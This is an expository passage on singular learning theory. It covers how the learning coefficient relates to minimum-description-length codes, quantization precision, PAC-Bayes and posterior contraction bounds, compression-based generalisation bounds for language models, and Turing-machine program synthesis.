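The regions around neighbouring net points overlap, so their shares can add up to more than one, and Kraft's inequality then rules out these exact lengths. Urdshals and colleagues treat the lengths as approximate and rely on careful spacing of the points. If no parameter lies in more than N regions, adding log₂ N bits to every codeword satisfies the inequality. With well-spaced points, N does not grow as ε shrinks, so the bounded remainder can include the correction.

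Once the data arrive, the sender finds the maximum-likelihood distribution, the one in the model that gives the data the highest probability. The sender transmits the codeword of the net point nearest to this distribution, then encodes the data with the net point's distribution. The redundancy is the length of the codeword plus the extra code length from encoding the data with the net point's distribution instead of the true distribution.

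A smaller ε makes the net point fit the data better, but it also makes the regions smaller and the codewords longer. Leaving out constants and the multiplicity, the total code length is λ log(1/ε) + nε, which is smallest at ε = λ/n. With λ = 1/2, raising the tolerance from 1/n to 100/n shortens the codeword by 2.3 nats but lengthens the encoded data by 99 nats. Lowering it to 1/(100n) lengthens the codeword by 2.3 nats and shortens the encoded data by at most one nat. Even an infinitely fine net would not help further, because the maximum-likelihood distribution itself has a divergence of order 1/n from the true distribution. The proof therefore sets ε = a/n for a large constant a.

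The remaining step is to find the volume. The volume law describes the region around the true distribution q, but the codeword depends on the region around p\*, which varies with the data. Divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, so p\* being close to q does not guarantee that the two regions are similar. The proof therefore requires every distribution in the model to give every outcome a probability of at least δ > 0. D(q‖p) then lies between 1/2 and 1/(2δ) times the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, so divergences obey a triangle inequality up to a constant factor.

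It follows that, for some constant C, the region around p\* at tolerance Cε contains the region around q at tolerance ε and lies inside the region around q at a larger fixed multiple of ε. The volume shrinks like ε^λ, so multiplying ε by a constant changes the volume by only a constant factor and the codeword length by only a constant number of bits. The codeword length is therefore λ log(1/ε) − (m−1) log log(1/ε) plus a bounded term. Substituting ε = a/n gives the theorem.

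The extra code length for the data must also stay bounded. A theorem of Watanabe on maximum likelihood bounds its average part, n·D(q‖p\*). For the random part, Urdshals and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms can be from its mean. Their version applies to a distribution fixed in advance, but the net point depends on the data. This gap is easy to close when there are finitely many outcomes, because the observed frequencies, the net point and the true distribution all lie within a distance of order 1/√n of each other, so n times the squared distance stays bounded.

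### The cost with a million examples

The table gives codeword lengths for two parameters that each range from −1 to 1, with n = 1,000,000 and ε = 1/n. The last column is −log₂ of the exact share of the square.

| Loss | λ | λ log₂ n | Exact length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A simpler code for regular models places a rectangular grid over the parameters, with a spacing of about 1/√n. Here the grid has 2,000 values for each parameter, so a pair takes 22 bits. When the loss is w₁², half of those bits specify the second parameter, which has no effect. The volume-based code avoids this waste because all settings that give nearly the same distribution share one codeword.

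### Which assumptions hold for language models

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, each with probability at least δ, that the examples are independent, and that the truth is realizable. It also assumes the usual conditions of singular learning theory, such as an analytic loss and a compact parameter space.

Independence fails if each word fragment, or token, counts as an example, because every token depends on the ones before it. Urdshals and colleagues call this a "severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. They instead count a whole context window, the longest stretch of text the model can process at once, as a single example. This is a reasonable description of how a training program feeds text to a model, but it leaves out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is also of little help in understanding capabilities, which depend on long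 continuations of a given prompt.

With whole windows as outcomes, the sample space is still finite but very large. The Pythia language models, which Urdshals and colleagues use in their experiments, process 2,048 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. There are therefore about 10^9,600 possible windows, so δ is at most 10^(−9,600). The constants in the volume comparison grow at least as fast as 1/δ, so the proof allows the remainder to reach at least 32,000λ bits. For a billion windows, the leading term λ log₂ n is only about 30λ bits. The true remainder may be far smaller, but the proof does not show this, so it puts no useful limit on the code length at realistic data sizes.

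Realizability almost certainly fails as well, since there is no reason a fixed-size transformer should reproduce the distribution of internet text exactly. The redundancy then includes a term proportional to n, so a better fit eventually outweighs a lower λ, as with the free energy. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.001 nats per example. The simpler solution gives the shorter message up to about 530,000 examples, and the more accurate one does after that.

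### Simplicity relative to the model

Urdshals and colleagues chose to base codeword lengths on parameter volumes. The theorem shows that this choice gives an efficient code, but it doesn't show that hypotheses with short codewords are simple in any other sense.

The earlier toy model f(x) = w₁w₂²x shows the effect of the choice. Suppose both parameters range from −1 to 1, and the inputs are scaled so that the divergence equals the squared difference between slopes. At a tolerance of one millionth, about 1,000 slopes are distinguishable from the data. A uniform code would use ten bits for each. The volume-based code uses 4.0 bits for a slope of 0 and 11.2 bits for a slope of 0.5.

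In the comments on the post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory accepts that it measures complexity relative to the model. In the commenter's view, Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a machine, while the local learning coefficient measures the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost correct.

The two-part code nonetheless has a connection to program length, in the form of an upper bound. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) use the two-part code as inspiration for a single program that works for every n. They prove that, for suitable computable models and a realizable truth, the code length of the data under the Solomonoff prior is at most the code length under the true distribution plus λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. The constant includes the length of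 a program that describes the model. Since this is only an upper bound, a high λ does not rule out a short program unrelated to the model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* instead starts from Kolmogorov complexity and uses it to design description-length objectives for transformers. In the limit of growing model resources, minimising such an objective achieves optimal compression up to an additive constant. This link to program length comes from the design of the objective, and an ordinary architecture has no such guarantee.

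### From code lengths to bits per weight

Engineers often shrink a network by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument that λ also controls how coarse the rounding can be.

Suppose the network has d weights and the grid has spacing h. Each grid cell then has a volume proportional to h^d. Rounding is certainly safe if the cell around the solution lies inside the region where the loss rises by at most ε. Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one, that the cell has no more volume than the region:

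h^d ≤ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The number of values per weight grows like 1/h, so the number of bits per weight at the limit is

b\* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

with a correction of order (log log 1/ε)/d. In a regular model, where λ = d/2, this gives ½ log₂(1/ε), which is correct for a round bowl.

The weak step is requiring only that a cell have less volume than the low-loss region, which is necessary for the cell to fit inside the region but not sufficient. In the earlier example, with loss w₁² and a tolerance of one millionth, the formula gives five bits per weight, or a spacing of about 0.032. The cell has an area of 0.001 and the low-loss strip has an area of 0.004, so the volume condition holds. But the strip is only 0.002 wide, and rounding can move w₁ by 0.016, which raises the loss to 250 times the tolerance. If the strip lay at a random position, the chance that it contained any grid point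 would be about 6%.

A grid with the same spacing for every weight needs ten bits per weight here, because the most sensitive direction determines the spacing. Giving w₁ ten bits and w₂ none still achieves the formula's total of ten. So b\* is a plausible average for a scheme that adapts its precision to the loss, but only a lower limit on the precision that guarantees safe uniform rounding. If one weight in a hundred affects the loss, and does so quadratically, that limit is too low by a factor of about 100.

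### Flat minima and boxes that fit

An early MDL argument about neural networks did require the cell to fit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with similarly small error, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and the longer article *Flat Minima* (1997). Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe.

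Their algorithm looks for a solution surrounded by a large box, with edges parallel to the weight axes, in which every point has tolerable error. The description length of the weights is the sum of −log Δwᵢ, where Δwᵢ is half the box's edge length for weight i. Different weights can therefore have different precisions, which a uniform grid does not allow. The algorithm adds this sum to the training error and minimises the total by gradient descent.

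In one experiment, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on 200 noisy points in two classes. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this rate, and flat-minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Flat-minimum search also left only one hidden unit active, which was all the task required.

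Axis-parallel boxes fit diagonal regions poorly. For the loss (w₁ − w₂)², the solutions lie along a diagonal, and at a tolerance of one millionth the low-loss strip takes ten bits to specify. The largest axis-parallel box inside that strip is much smaller, so it takes 22 bits.

The argument differs from the singular theory mainly in that it relies on curvature. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber approximate the network's outputs as linear in the weights near the solution, so each edge length of the box is inversely proportional to the size of the output's derivative with respect to that weight. For squared error near a good fit, the squares of these derivatives determine the curvature. If a derivative is zero, the approximate box is infinitely long in that direction. In the model f(x) = w₁w₂²x, both derivatives vanish at the solution (1, 0), but the loss still rises as w₂⁴ when w₂ moves away from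 0. The linear approximation omits this rise, whereas the LLC of 1/4 reflects it.

Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy matters more than curvature because it determines the coefficient of log n. If one direction becomes 100 times more sharply curved, the code grows by 3.3 bits, however many examples there are. But this ranking holds only in the limit of large n. If a regular model with a million parameters becomes 100 times more sharply curved in every direction, the code grows by 3.3 million bits. The leading term at n = 1,000,000 is ten million bits. At a fixed tolerance, curvature can therefore account for a large part of the difference between two networks.

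### Coding the data and storing the weights

Transmitting the data does not require a box or grid cell that fits inside the low-loss region. This follows from an argument that Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993 in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They called coding every weight with the same precision "a terrible waste of bits" and proposed sending noisy weights instead.

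The sender starts with a probability distribution Q over good weights and uses a string of random bits to pick one precise setting from it. The sender transmits that setting with a code based on an agreed prior P, followed by the errors of the resulting network. The receiver, who already has the inputs, can reconstruct the correct outputs, run the same learning algorithm and recover Q. From Q and the chosen setting, the receiver can also work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so the "bits back" scheme subtracts them from the message length. Greater precision in the weights lengthens their code and the string of recovered bits equally, so it cancels out, and the expected net length of the weights' description is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P.

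*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) applies this to a region of similar networks. If Q is uniform on the region and P is uniform on the whole parameter space, the description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the region's volume, whatever the region's shape. The theorem gives the same expression for the codeword length.

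The receiver needs the data to rerun the training and get bits back. Someone who receives only a working copy of the network cannot do this, so a short code for the data does not imply a small file for the weights.

In a prequential code, the sender encodes each block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver repeats the training after decoding each block, so the sender never transmits the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), by Blier and Ollivier, reports that deep networks compressed their training data in experiments, even when the code length accounted for the parameters. Yang and colleagues stress that every bit of a prequential code encodes a label. They prove that when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected amount by which the code's length exceeds the final network's training loss is an upper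 bound on a description length for the trained weights.

Stored weights take up many more bits than λ log n. According to *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), each weight in a common 16-bit format contains about 10 to 12 bits of information, because trained weights use only a narrow range of exponents. Urdshals and colleagues obtain LLC estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. An LLC of 500 with a billion examples gives a leading term of about 15,000 bits for the entire network. Urdshals and colleagues list such low values as a problem with current estimates.

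Even a correct λ would not give the constant in the volume law. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. For Pythia 31M, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random initial weights behave like the trained network to within 0.01 nats. This corresponds to a code length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits the file format uses. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, which overstates the code length, and a code based on the initial distribution needs many bits for weights that training has moved far from it.

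## Finite-sample theory: PAC-Bayes bounds and posterior contraction

The free energy formula is asymptotic, and at realistic sample sizes its remainder can be larger than its leading terms. PAC-Bayes bounds hold at every sample size, and posterior contraction theorems describe how fast the posterior concentrates near the truth. Both depend on V(ε), the prior probability that the loss is within ε of the best, so the learning coefficient appears in both.

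### A bound for every sample size

David McAllester proved an early PAC-Bayes bound in 1999. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, give it in the following form for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, every distribution ρ over parameters satisfies

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[Rₙ] + √( [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8] / (2n − 1) ).

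Here R(w) is the population loss of a parameter and Rₙ(w) is its training loss, so the two expectations are average losses when w is drawn from ρ. The prior φ must be chosen before seeing the data, but ρ may depend on the data in any way. KL(ρ‖φ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from ρ to the prior, and δ is the chance of drawing data for which the bound fails. The terms (5/2) log n and 8 come from the proof. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 100 nats, the square root is 0.082, so if the average training loss is 0.05, the bound on the average population loss is 0.132.

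The proof begins with a single parameter chosen in advance, for which a large gap between training and population loss is exponentially unlikely. It follows that the gap is small for most parameters, weighted by the prior. The last step moves from the prior to ρ, using the inequality

log E_φ[e^h] ≥ E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖φ),

which holds for any function h of the parameters. If ρ stays close to the prior, the guarantee carries over almost unchanged. If ρ concentrates on a tiny part of parameter space, the divergence is large and the guarantee is weak.

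### From prior mass to an error rate

Let ρ be the prior restricted to the parameters with excess loss at most ε, and rescaled to total one. Its density is 1/V(ε) times the prior density everywhere on that set, so

KL(ρ‖φ) = log(1/V(ε)).

By the volume law, this is λ log(1/ε) − (m−1) log log(1/ε) plus a constant. It appears under a square root in McAllester's bound, which gives an error of order √(λ log n / n).

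A faster rate holds under a Bernstein condition, which requires the variance of a parameter's excess loss to be at most a constant multiple of its mean. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) covers bounds of this kind. They apply to the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior by e^(−ωnRₙ(w)) for some learning rate ω > 0. The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the case where the loss is the negative log probability and ω = 1. For a small enough ω, the expected excess loss is at most

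2ε + 2B · log(1/V(ε))/n,

where B is a constant from the Bernstein condition. Setting ε = 1/n makes the first term negligible and leaves a bound of order λ log n / n.

The Bayesian learner's asymptotic error is λ/n, which is smaller than the bound's λ log n / n. With λ = 10 and a million examples, λ/n is 0.00001 and λ log n / n is 0.00014. The logarithm appears because the bound counts the length of the whole code. A learner whose error after k examples is λ/k has a total error of about λ log n over n examples. Dividing by n gives the average error over the sequence, which is higher than the error at the end.

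Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, prove a bound on this average that needs only prior mass. For any n and ε, the expected total redundancy of Bayesian prediction is at most nε + log(1/V(ε)). To see how close the bound is, consider the earlier product model y = abx, with a and b uniform on [−2, 2] and a true slope of zero. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, V(ε) is 6.1% and the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with 2.9 from the full noise-free integral. With two unrelated inputs, V(ε) is 0.039% and the bound is 8.8 nats, compared with 7.8.

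Olivier Catoni removed the logarithm from a bound on the final error by replacing the prior φ(w) with a localized one, proportional to φ(w)e^(−βR(w)) with β of order n. Under the original prior, the parameters with excess loss below 1/n have mass of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Localizing divides this mass by a normalizing constant that shrinks at the same rate, so the new mass, and hence the divergence, no longer depends on n. Alquier obtains a rate of d/n this way, where d is a dimension that Catoni defined from the prior and the loss. Such a bound cannot be evaluated directly because the localized prior depends on the unknown population loss. *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) describes how further PAC-Bayes inequalities replace the unknown terms with estimates from the data.

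### Posterior contraction

A contraction theorem gives a radius around the true distribution that contains nearly all of the posterior as n grows. The standard one is by Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000). Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, state it for a sequence of radii εₙ that shrink to zero while nεₙ² grows without limit. Distances are in the Hellinger metric, the square root of ∫(√p − √q)². The theorem has three conditions, for some constant C > 0 and some subset of the model that may grow with n:

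1. At most e^(nεₙ²) balls of radius εₙ are needed to cover the subset.
2. The prior mass outside the subset is at most e^(−(C+4)nεₙ²).
3. The prior gives mass at least e^(−Cnεₙ²) to the distributions for which both the mean and the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio against the truth are below εₙ².

The posterior mass farther than Mεₙ from the truth then tends to zero, for a large enough constant M.

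The learning coefficient λ controls the third condition. The mean of the log-likelihood ratio is K(w), and singular learning theory assumes that its variance is at most a constant multiple of K near the optimum. The prior mass in the condition is therefore about V(εₙ²), up to a constant factor in the tolerance. If εₙ² = A log n / n, the volume law gives a mass of at least about n^(−λ), and the condition requires n^(−CA). It holds when CA is at least λ, so the prior-mass condition permits a squared radius of order λ log n / n. In a fixed model, λ changes the constant in this rate but not the power of n.

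The posterior probability of a set is a ratio, and the third condition, on prior mass near the truth, keeps its denominator, the evidence, from being too small. The numerator could still be large if some distant distribution happened to fit the data well. The proof rules this out with statistical tests, each of which uses the data to distinguish the truth from one distant ball of distributions. Each test has an exponentially small chance of error, but the proof needs one for every ball, so the number of balls must not grow faster than the error probabilities shrink.

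That count depends on the size of the whole model, which λ does not measure. In the linear network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, λ = 22 when the correct output is always zero. The network can represent every matrix of rank at most five, a set of dimension 75, and covering this set takes about n^37.5 balls of radius near 1/√n. The first condition therefore requires A to be at least about 37.5 unless the prior concentrates on a smaller set. Martin and Hong note that such global requirements often slow the overall rate, and that their bound on average prediction error avoids them.

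### Singular evidence bounds with elementary proofs

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, replace Watanabe's complex analysis with elementary probability. They start from Hironaka's coordinates uⱼ on the unit cube, where K and the prior density are products of powers of the uⱼ, with exponents 2kⱼ and hⱼ respectively. Then −log K is a sum of independent terms −log(uⱼ^(2kⱼ)), each exponentially distributed under the prior with rate (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ).

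The event K ≤ ε occurs exactly when this sum exceeds log(1/ε). The terms with the smallest rate have the heaviest tails, so they determine the event's probability. If m terms share the smallest rate λ, their sum has a gamma distribution with rate λ and shape m. Its tail beyond log(1/ε) is proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), which is the volume law. Bhattacharya and colleagues deduce that the noise-free evidence lies between two constant multiples of n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), where the constants depend on the model but not on n.

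They also ask how much is lost by approximating the posterior with a distribution ρ that treats the coordinates as independent. The approximation is better when n·E_ρ[K] + KL(ρ‖φ) is smaller, which is the same trade-off as in PAC-Bayes theory. They prove that the best independent approximation brings this sum to λ log n plus a constant. For the cross w₁²w₂², confining w₁ to a width of 1/√n and leaving w₂ free gives ½ log n plus a constant. This captures one arm of the cross but misses the log log n reduction from the crossing. The theorem applies in Hironaka's coordinates, which are unknown for most networks, and a distribution that treats the original weights as independent may do worse.

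### An explicit bound for Gibbs posteriors

Wang and Yang combine the PAC-Bayes argument with the learning coefficient in a single theorem, published in April 2026. Their main assumption is a form of the Bernstein condition with constants L and b. For every parameter, the random excess loss ℓ must satisfy

E[e^(ω(ℓ − R))] ≤ e^(ω²LR/2) whenever |ω| ≤ 1/(2b),

where R is now the population excess loss. The fluctuations must therefore become small as R approaches zero, and large deviations must be rare. Wang and Yang verify this for squared loss with bounded predictions and light-tailed noise. They also verify it for logistic loss near the optimum, when the predictions are bounded and the true class probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

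For a learning rate ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b), they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the average excess loss under the Gibbs posterior is at most

2/[(1 − ωL/2)ωn] × [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀],

where C₀ does not depend on n. The usual PAC-Bayes argument bounds population loss by training loss, which leaves a random quantity on the right-hand side. Wang and Yang add a second inequality in the opposite direction. Together the two give a bound that contains only the population loss, and choosing the best ρ turns it into the noise-free integral whose logarithm the volume law supplies.

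The factor in front is large. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation one, L is 36, and the factor is smallest at ω = 1/36, where it equals 144/n. For a million examples, the leading term is then about 1,990λ/n, while the ordinary Bayesian learner's mean squared error is about 2λ/n. Part of this gap arises because such a small learning rate spreads out the Gibbs posterior and raises its average excess loss to about 36λ/n, and the rest arises because the bound is loose.

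**Matrix completion.** The first application is the recovery of a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r from noisy observations of randomly chosen entries. The model writes the matrix as a product UV with inner dimension H, larger than r. Its learning coefficient is the one Aoyagi and Watanabe found for reduced-rank regression. (When H + d₁ + d₂ + r is odd and H exceeds r + |d₁ − d₂|, the formula printed in Wang and Yang's theorem is too low by 1/4, as their own minimisation shows.)

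The coefficient λ is most favourable when the matrix is very unbalanced. Suppose 100,000 users rate 20 categories, the true rank is 2 and H is 10. Half the number of parameters is 500,100, but λ is only 100,090. This is just 72 more than half the dimension of the set of rank-2 matrices, which is 200,036. λ is this small because setting the surplus rows of the small factor to zero makes the surplus columns of the large factor irrelevant.

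Wang and Yang also track the constant, which in this problem is much larger than the leading term. For a 100 × 100 matrix with r = 1 and H = 5, λ is 295.5, so λ log n is about 2,700 nats with 10,000 observations. Their constant is about 640,000 nats, even without the terms that depend on the true matrix. With the factor of 144, the bound on mean squared error falls below 4, the largest possible value for entries between −1 and 1, only after about 23 million observations, or 2,300 per entry. The proof uses loose volume estimates at every step, so a more careful calculation would probably give a much smaller constant.

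For deep ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on λ that Nagayasu and Watanabe derived in 2023. If a smaller ReLU network computes the true function, λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in that smaller network, however large the trained network is. The bound requires each layer of the trained network to be at least as wide as the corresponding layer of the smaller one, and any extra layers to be at least as wide as the smaller network's last hidden layer.

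Surplus ReLU units add nothing to this bound because, on bounded inputs, a sufficiently negative bias makes a unit output zero everywhere, so its other weights can vary freely. In the earlier example, with ten inputs, one output and two of 20 hidden units needed, the bound is 12.5, compared with 21 for smooth units. It can still be loose. The weights of each needed unit can be rescaled along one direction without changing the network's output, and accounting for this lowers the bound to 11.5. Wang and Yang give no lower bound on λ for these networks.

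Only the coefficient of log n is independent of network size. If one randomly drawn unit in a thousand is inactive on all inputs, an argument that relies on inactive units adds 6.9 nats per surplus unit, or 6.9 million nats for a million of them. Wang and Yang's theorem includes such terms in an unevaluated constant, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Estimating an effective dimension from learning curves

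A learning curve gives a more empirical way to estimate a similar quantity. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) defines a model's learning capacity as N² times the second derivative of the log evidence with respect to the sample size N. If the log evidence is a linear term minus λ log N, the learning capacity is exactly λ. The multiplicity adds a correction that vanishes slowly, like 1/log N.

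Each new example raises the expected free energy by the expected prediction loss, so the capacity measures how fast test loss falls as data are added. This lets Chen and colleagues estimate the capacity without computing any evidence. At each of about 15 sample sizes, they draw four data sets, split each into five folds, and train five networks per fold, for 100 networks per sample size. They then fit a smooth curve to the test losses and differentiate it.

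| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| All-CNN | CIFAR-10 images | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 images | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |

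At 50,000 training images, a capacity of 5,805 implies that doubling the data would lower the Wide ResNet's test loss by about 0.06. All five capacities are tiny compared with the number of weights. Chen and colleagues report that networks with a smaller capacity usually have a lower test loss at the same sample size. The two CIFAR-10 networks are an exception. The Wide ResNet has the higher estimated capacity and the lower test loss (0.43 against 0.53), although the error ranges overlap.

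These are estimates of λ only if the trained networks predict like a Bayesian average. Each network here is a single setting of the weights, which in a singular model generally has a larger error than that average. The slope also depends on how well the optimiser works at each sample size.

### Numerical guarantees for trained networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained influential early PAC-Bayes guarantees for overparameterized networks in 2017. They centred a Gaussian prior on the random initial weights and a Gaussian posterior ρ near the trained weights, then adjusted ρ, including its width for each weight, to minimise the bound. On a two-class version of the MNIST digits, their bounds on the test error rate were roughly 16 to 22%, while the actual rates were about 3%. Like Hinton and van Camp's method, theirs favours solutions whose weights tolerate noise.

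Later work mostly replaced the wide distribution with a single compressed network. If a prefix code serves as the prior, a distribution concentrated on a network h with a codeword of L(h) bits has a divergence of L(h) ln 2. For error rates, the corresponding bound is

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( [L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the development of this approach. Zhou and colleagues (2019) shortened the code by removing or rounding weights. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounded the result, and used a universal prior, which assigns each network a probability based on its Kolmogorov complexity. In 2024 they extended the method to language models, whose losses are real numbers rather than just 0 or 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses models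 trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds for language-model pretraining. It encodes a student model by encoding the model's training data, which the student generates itself. At each step the student proposes many random batches, and a teacher trained on real data selects one. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so the message needs to contain only the index of the selected batch. This takes about as many bits as the divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, which is small when the two nearly agree. The receiver trains on the selected batches and ends with an identical student, without needing the teacher.

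For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, Qiu and colleagues report codes of about one bit per parameter. Their bound on the loss per token is

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures the variation of the loss. With 50,257 possible tokens, one bit per parameter gives C = 0.035. The terms without Σ then add 0.64 nats to the training loss. A code of four bits per parameter, the level behind the previous best bounds, would add 2.03 nats even if rounding the weights did no harm.

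Qiu and colleagues also find that the code length per parameter falls as a power law with model size, so the bound tightens as models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models have shorter total codes despite having more parameters. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. In their experiments, they calculate the message length without searching for the selected batches, because that search takes time exponential in the divergence.

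None of these numerical bounds uses λ. A valid bound based on an estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) would also need the constant in the volume law, or a direct lower limit on the prior mass. With the LLC alone, the same formula would add only about 0.001 nats to the training loss for an LLC of 500 and 20 billion tokens. However, Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the prior mass gave a code longer than the stored weights.

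### What a small bound implies about simplicity

A small bound establishes a kind of simplicity relative to the chosen prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) proves a converse for a bound due to Catoni. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most G, the prior must give a mass of at least (α/δ)·e^(−2G²n) to predictors with training error at most G/(1 − α), for every α between 0 and 1. With n = 60,000 examples, G = 5%, δ = 0.05 and α = 1/2, predictors with at most 10% training error must have about 5 × 10^(−130) of the prior mass, which corresponds to a code of only 430 bits.

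Compression bounds also distinguish networks that generalise from those that memorise. A network that fits random labels on 50,000 images in ten classes has zero training error and 90% true error. Except with a small probability, the bound holds, and the network's code must then be at least about 117,000 bits long. This applies to every network and to any prefix code fixed in advance. A network with no training errors and a bound that guarantees an error below 90% therefore has a shorter code than any network that memorised random labels for the same number of images.

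The comparison leaves out other networks that fit the real labels. A bound shows that training reached a solution with a short code, but not how many solutions with longer codes fit the data equally well or why training did not reach them. Lotfi and colleagues also chose a prior that favors short programs, so their bounds cannot show that random network weights are biased toward them too.

A requential code and the training code together give an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the student. At one bit per parameter, the requential code for a billion-parameter model would take 125 megabytes. This is short compared with the training data but far longer than any program people would ordinarily call a simple algorithm. The requential code also contains everything the student learned, including what it later forgot, so the shortest program could be much smaller.

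## Exact study of small programs: Turing machines as model parameters

Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as a large network, so we cannot compare that length with λ. We can work out both for programs small enough to write out as a table, and *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) builds a statistical model whose parameters are such programs.

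The programs run on Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of finitely many states. Its program has one instruction for each pair of a symbol and a state. Each instruction specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, stay or move right. With N symbols and M states, a program has MN instructions.

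### Programs with unreliable entries

Clift and colleagues replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values. A symbol entry then has N − 1 free probabilities, a state entry has M − 1 and a direction entry has two, which gives M + N per instruction and MN(M + N) in total. An ordinary program is a corner of this parameter space, where every distribution assigns probability 1 to a single value.

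A universal machine, which can run any program written on its description tape, executes these noisy programs. For each simulated step, it compares every instruction with the current symbol and state and copies the entries of any that match. It draws a new value each time it uses an uncertain entry, so if an entry determines a state that the machine later uses in six comparisons, it draws that entry six times, independently. After a fixed number of steps t, the simulated machine's state is the output, for example "accept" or "reject".

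The learner sees inputs with their correct outputs and has to infer the program. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, mix a small fraction μ of a fair coin toss into both the true outputs and the model's predictions. Near a correct program, K(w) then lies between two constant multiples of

H(w) = E[ p(wrong | x, w)² ],

where p(wrong | x, w) is the probability of a wrong output on input x, and E averages over the inputs. Constant factors don't affect λ, so H has the same learning coefficient as K.

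Removing the coin toss doubles every λ, because the loss on a single input becomes −log(1 − p(wrong)), where p(wrong) is the probability of a wrong output. When p(wrong) is small, this loss is proportional to p(wrong) rather than to its square. With the coin toss, the loss is proportional to the square only when p(wrong) is well below μ, so a learner with far fewer than 1/μ examples still behaves as if λ were doubled. The doubling is the same for all correct programs, so it does not change their ranking. The values of λ below are for the smoothed model unless otherwise noted.

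### A short program forces a low learning coefficient

Let c be the smallest product of used symbols and used states among all programs that solve the problem. Clift and colleagues prove that

λ ≤ (M + N)c/2.

The proof bounds λ by counting the parameters that affect the output. The shortest program uses c instructions. The others can hold any distributions without changing the output, because the machine never carries them out on the allowed inputs. The used instructions contain (M + N)c error probabilities. If each is below a small multiple of √ε, the probability of a wrong output is at most about √ε and H is at most ε. This region has a volume proportional to ε^((M+N)c/2), so λ is at most (M + N)c/2.

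Clift and colleagues state the theorem for the model without the coin toss. Their proof relies on a result by Watanabe for losses that rise quadratically, but without the coin toss the loss rises linearly, and the same count gives only (M + N)c.

For a fixed number of symbols and states, c is proportional to the length of the program's table. Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem. They argue that when the problem is to print one particular string from an empty tape, c agrees with the string's usual Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant factor, given enough time steps. This is a looser match than in the invariance theorem, which allows only an additive constant.

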